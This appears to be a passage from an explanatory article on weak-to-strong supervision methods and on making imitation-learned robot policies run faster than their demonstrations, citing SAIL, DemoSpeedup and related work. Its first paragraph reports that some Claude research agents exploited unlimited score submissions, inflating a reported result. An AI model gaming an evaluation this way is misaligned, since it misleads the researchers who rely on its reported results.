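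Better methods can recover far more of the gap, at least on a fixed test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in 800 hours of combined work. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, and some exploited this, so 0.97 probably overstates the progress. Their best method also worked on maths and code, while another worked on maths but not code. A third, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, gained 0.5 points, within the margin of error.

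A weak supervisor may also be more useful if it doesn't have to supply answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes critiques, which only need to point the strong model towards a better revision. Training on a filtered set of these critiques made strong models better at following instructions and answering hard science questions.

### Robots that move faster than the person guiding them

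Christiano notes on Arbital that robot controllers already do things that a person steering the robot by hand would find very difficult. Speed is a common example, because people are slow when they operate a robot remotely, as in the EasyMimic recordings. A policy cloned from their demonstrations copies the slow pace along with the skill.

Running the policy faster often makes it fail. Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, explain that a policy usually outputs a series of positions for the gripper, which a separate controller then tries to reach. With less time for each position, the controller misses by more, and the robot gets into situations that no recording covers. It may also run out of planned movements before the network has computed the next ones. Their system makes four changes:

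1. Each new plan has to continue the previous one smoothly, unless the robot has strayed too far from that plan.
2. The policy learns the positions that the robot actually reached in the demonstrations, not the ones the person commanded, and a more precise controller follows them.
3. The robot slows down for delicate steps, such as closing the gripper.
4. The robot carries out the rest of the old plan while the network computes a new one, and never moves so fast that it runs out of plan.

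The table compares this system in simulation with the same kind of policy, run at normal speed and simply sped up. Speeds are relative to the demonstrations and are measured only on successful attempts.

| Task | Normal speed, success | Simply faster, success | Simply faster, speed | SAIL, success | SAIL, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 95% | 1.6× | 100% | 4.0× |
| Can | 97% | 87% | 2.5× | 92% | 3.2× |
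| Square | 83% | 55% | 2.2× | 86% | 1.2× |
| Stack | 100% | 98% | 2.3× | 98% | 3.5× |
| Mug | 68% | 56% | 1.7× | 72% | 2.1× |

Success stayed close to its normal level on every task, but the high-precision Square task left little room for extra speed.

On real robots, SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts over seven tasks, compared with 34 for the simple speed-up. Its success rate ranged from 30% for folding cloth to 100% for a baking task. The trials included no runs at normal speed, so they can't show whether the extra speed reduced the success rate. The largest speed-up, 3.3 times, was in wiping a board, the only task where SAIL succeeded less often than the simple speed-up (7 times out of 10 against 9).

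Another option is to speed up the recordings before training. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) first trains an ordinary policy and uses it to measure how much the demonstrated actions vary at each moment. Where they vary little, the task probably needs precision, so it speeds those moments up less. The resulting policies ran up to three times faster with no loss of success. Some succeeded more often, because a shorter task involves fewer decisions that can go wrong. *SpeedTuning* (2026) instead adds a small amount of reinforcement learning to a trained policy, and *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) bases its speed on videos of people using their own hands.

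All these methods assume that the same movements still work at a higher speed. That holds for reaching across a table, but less well once the robot touches something. In the simulated Can task, the faster robot sometimes threw the can out of the workspace. A policy that matches its demonstrator at normal speed may also perform worse than the demonstrator when the speed changes, so *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) proposes testing both at a range of speeds.
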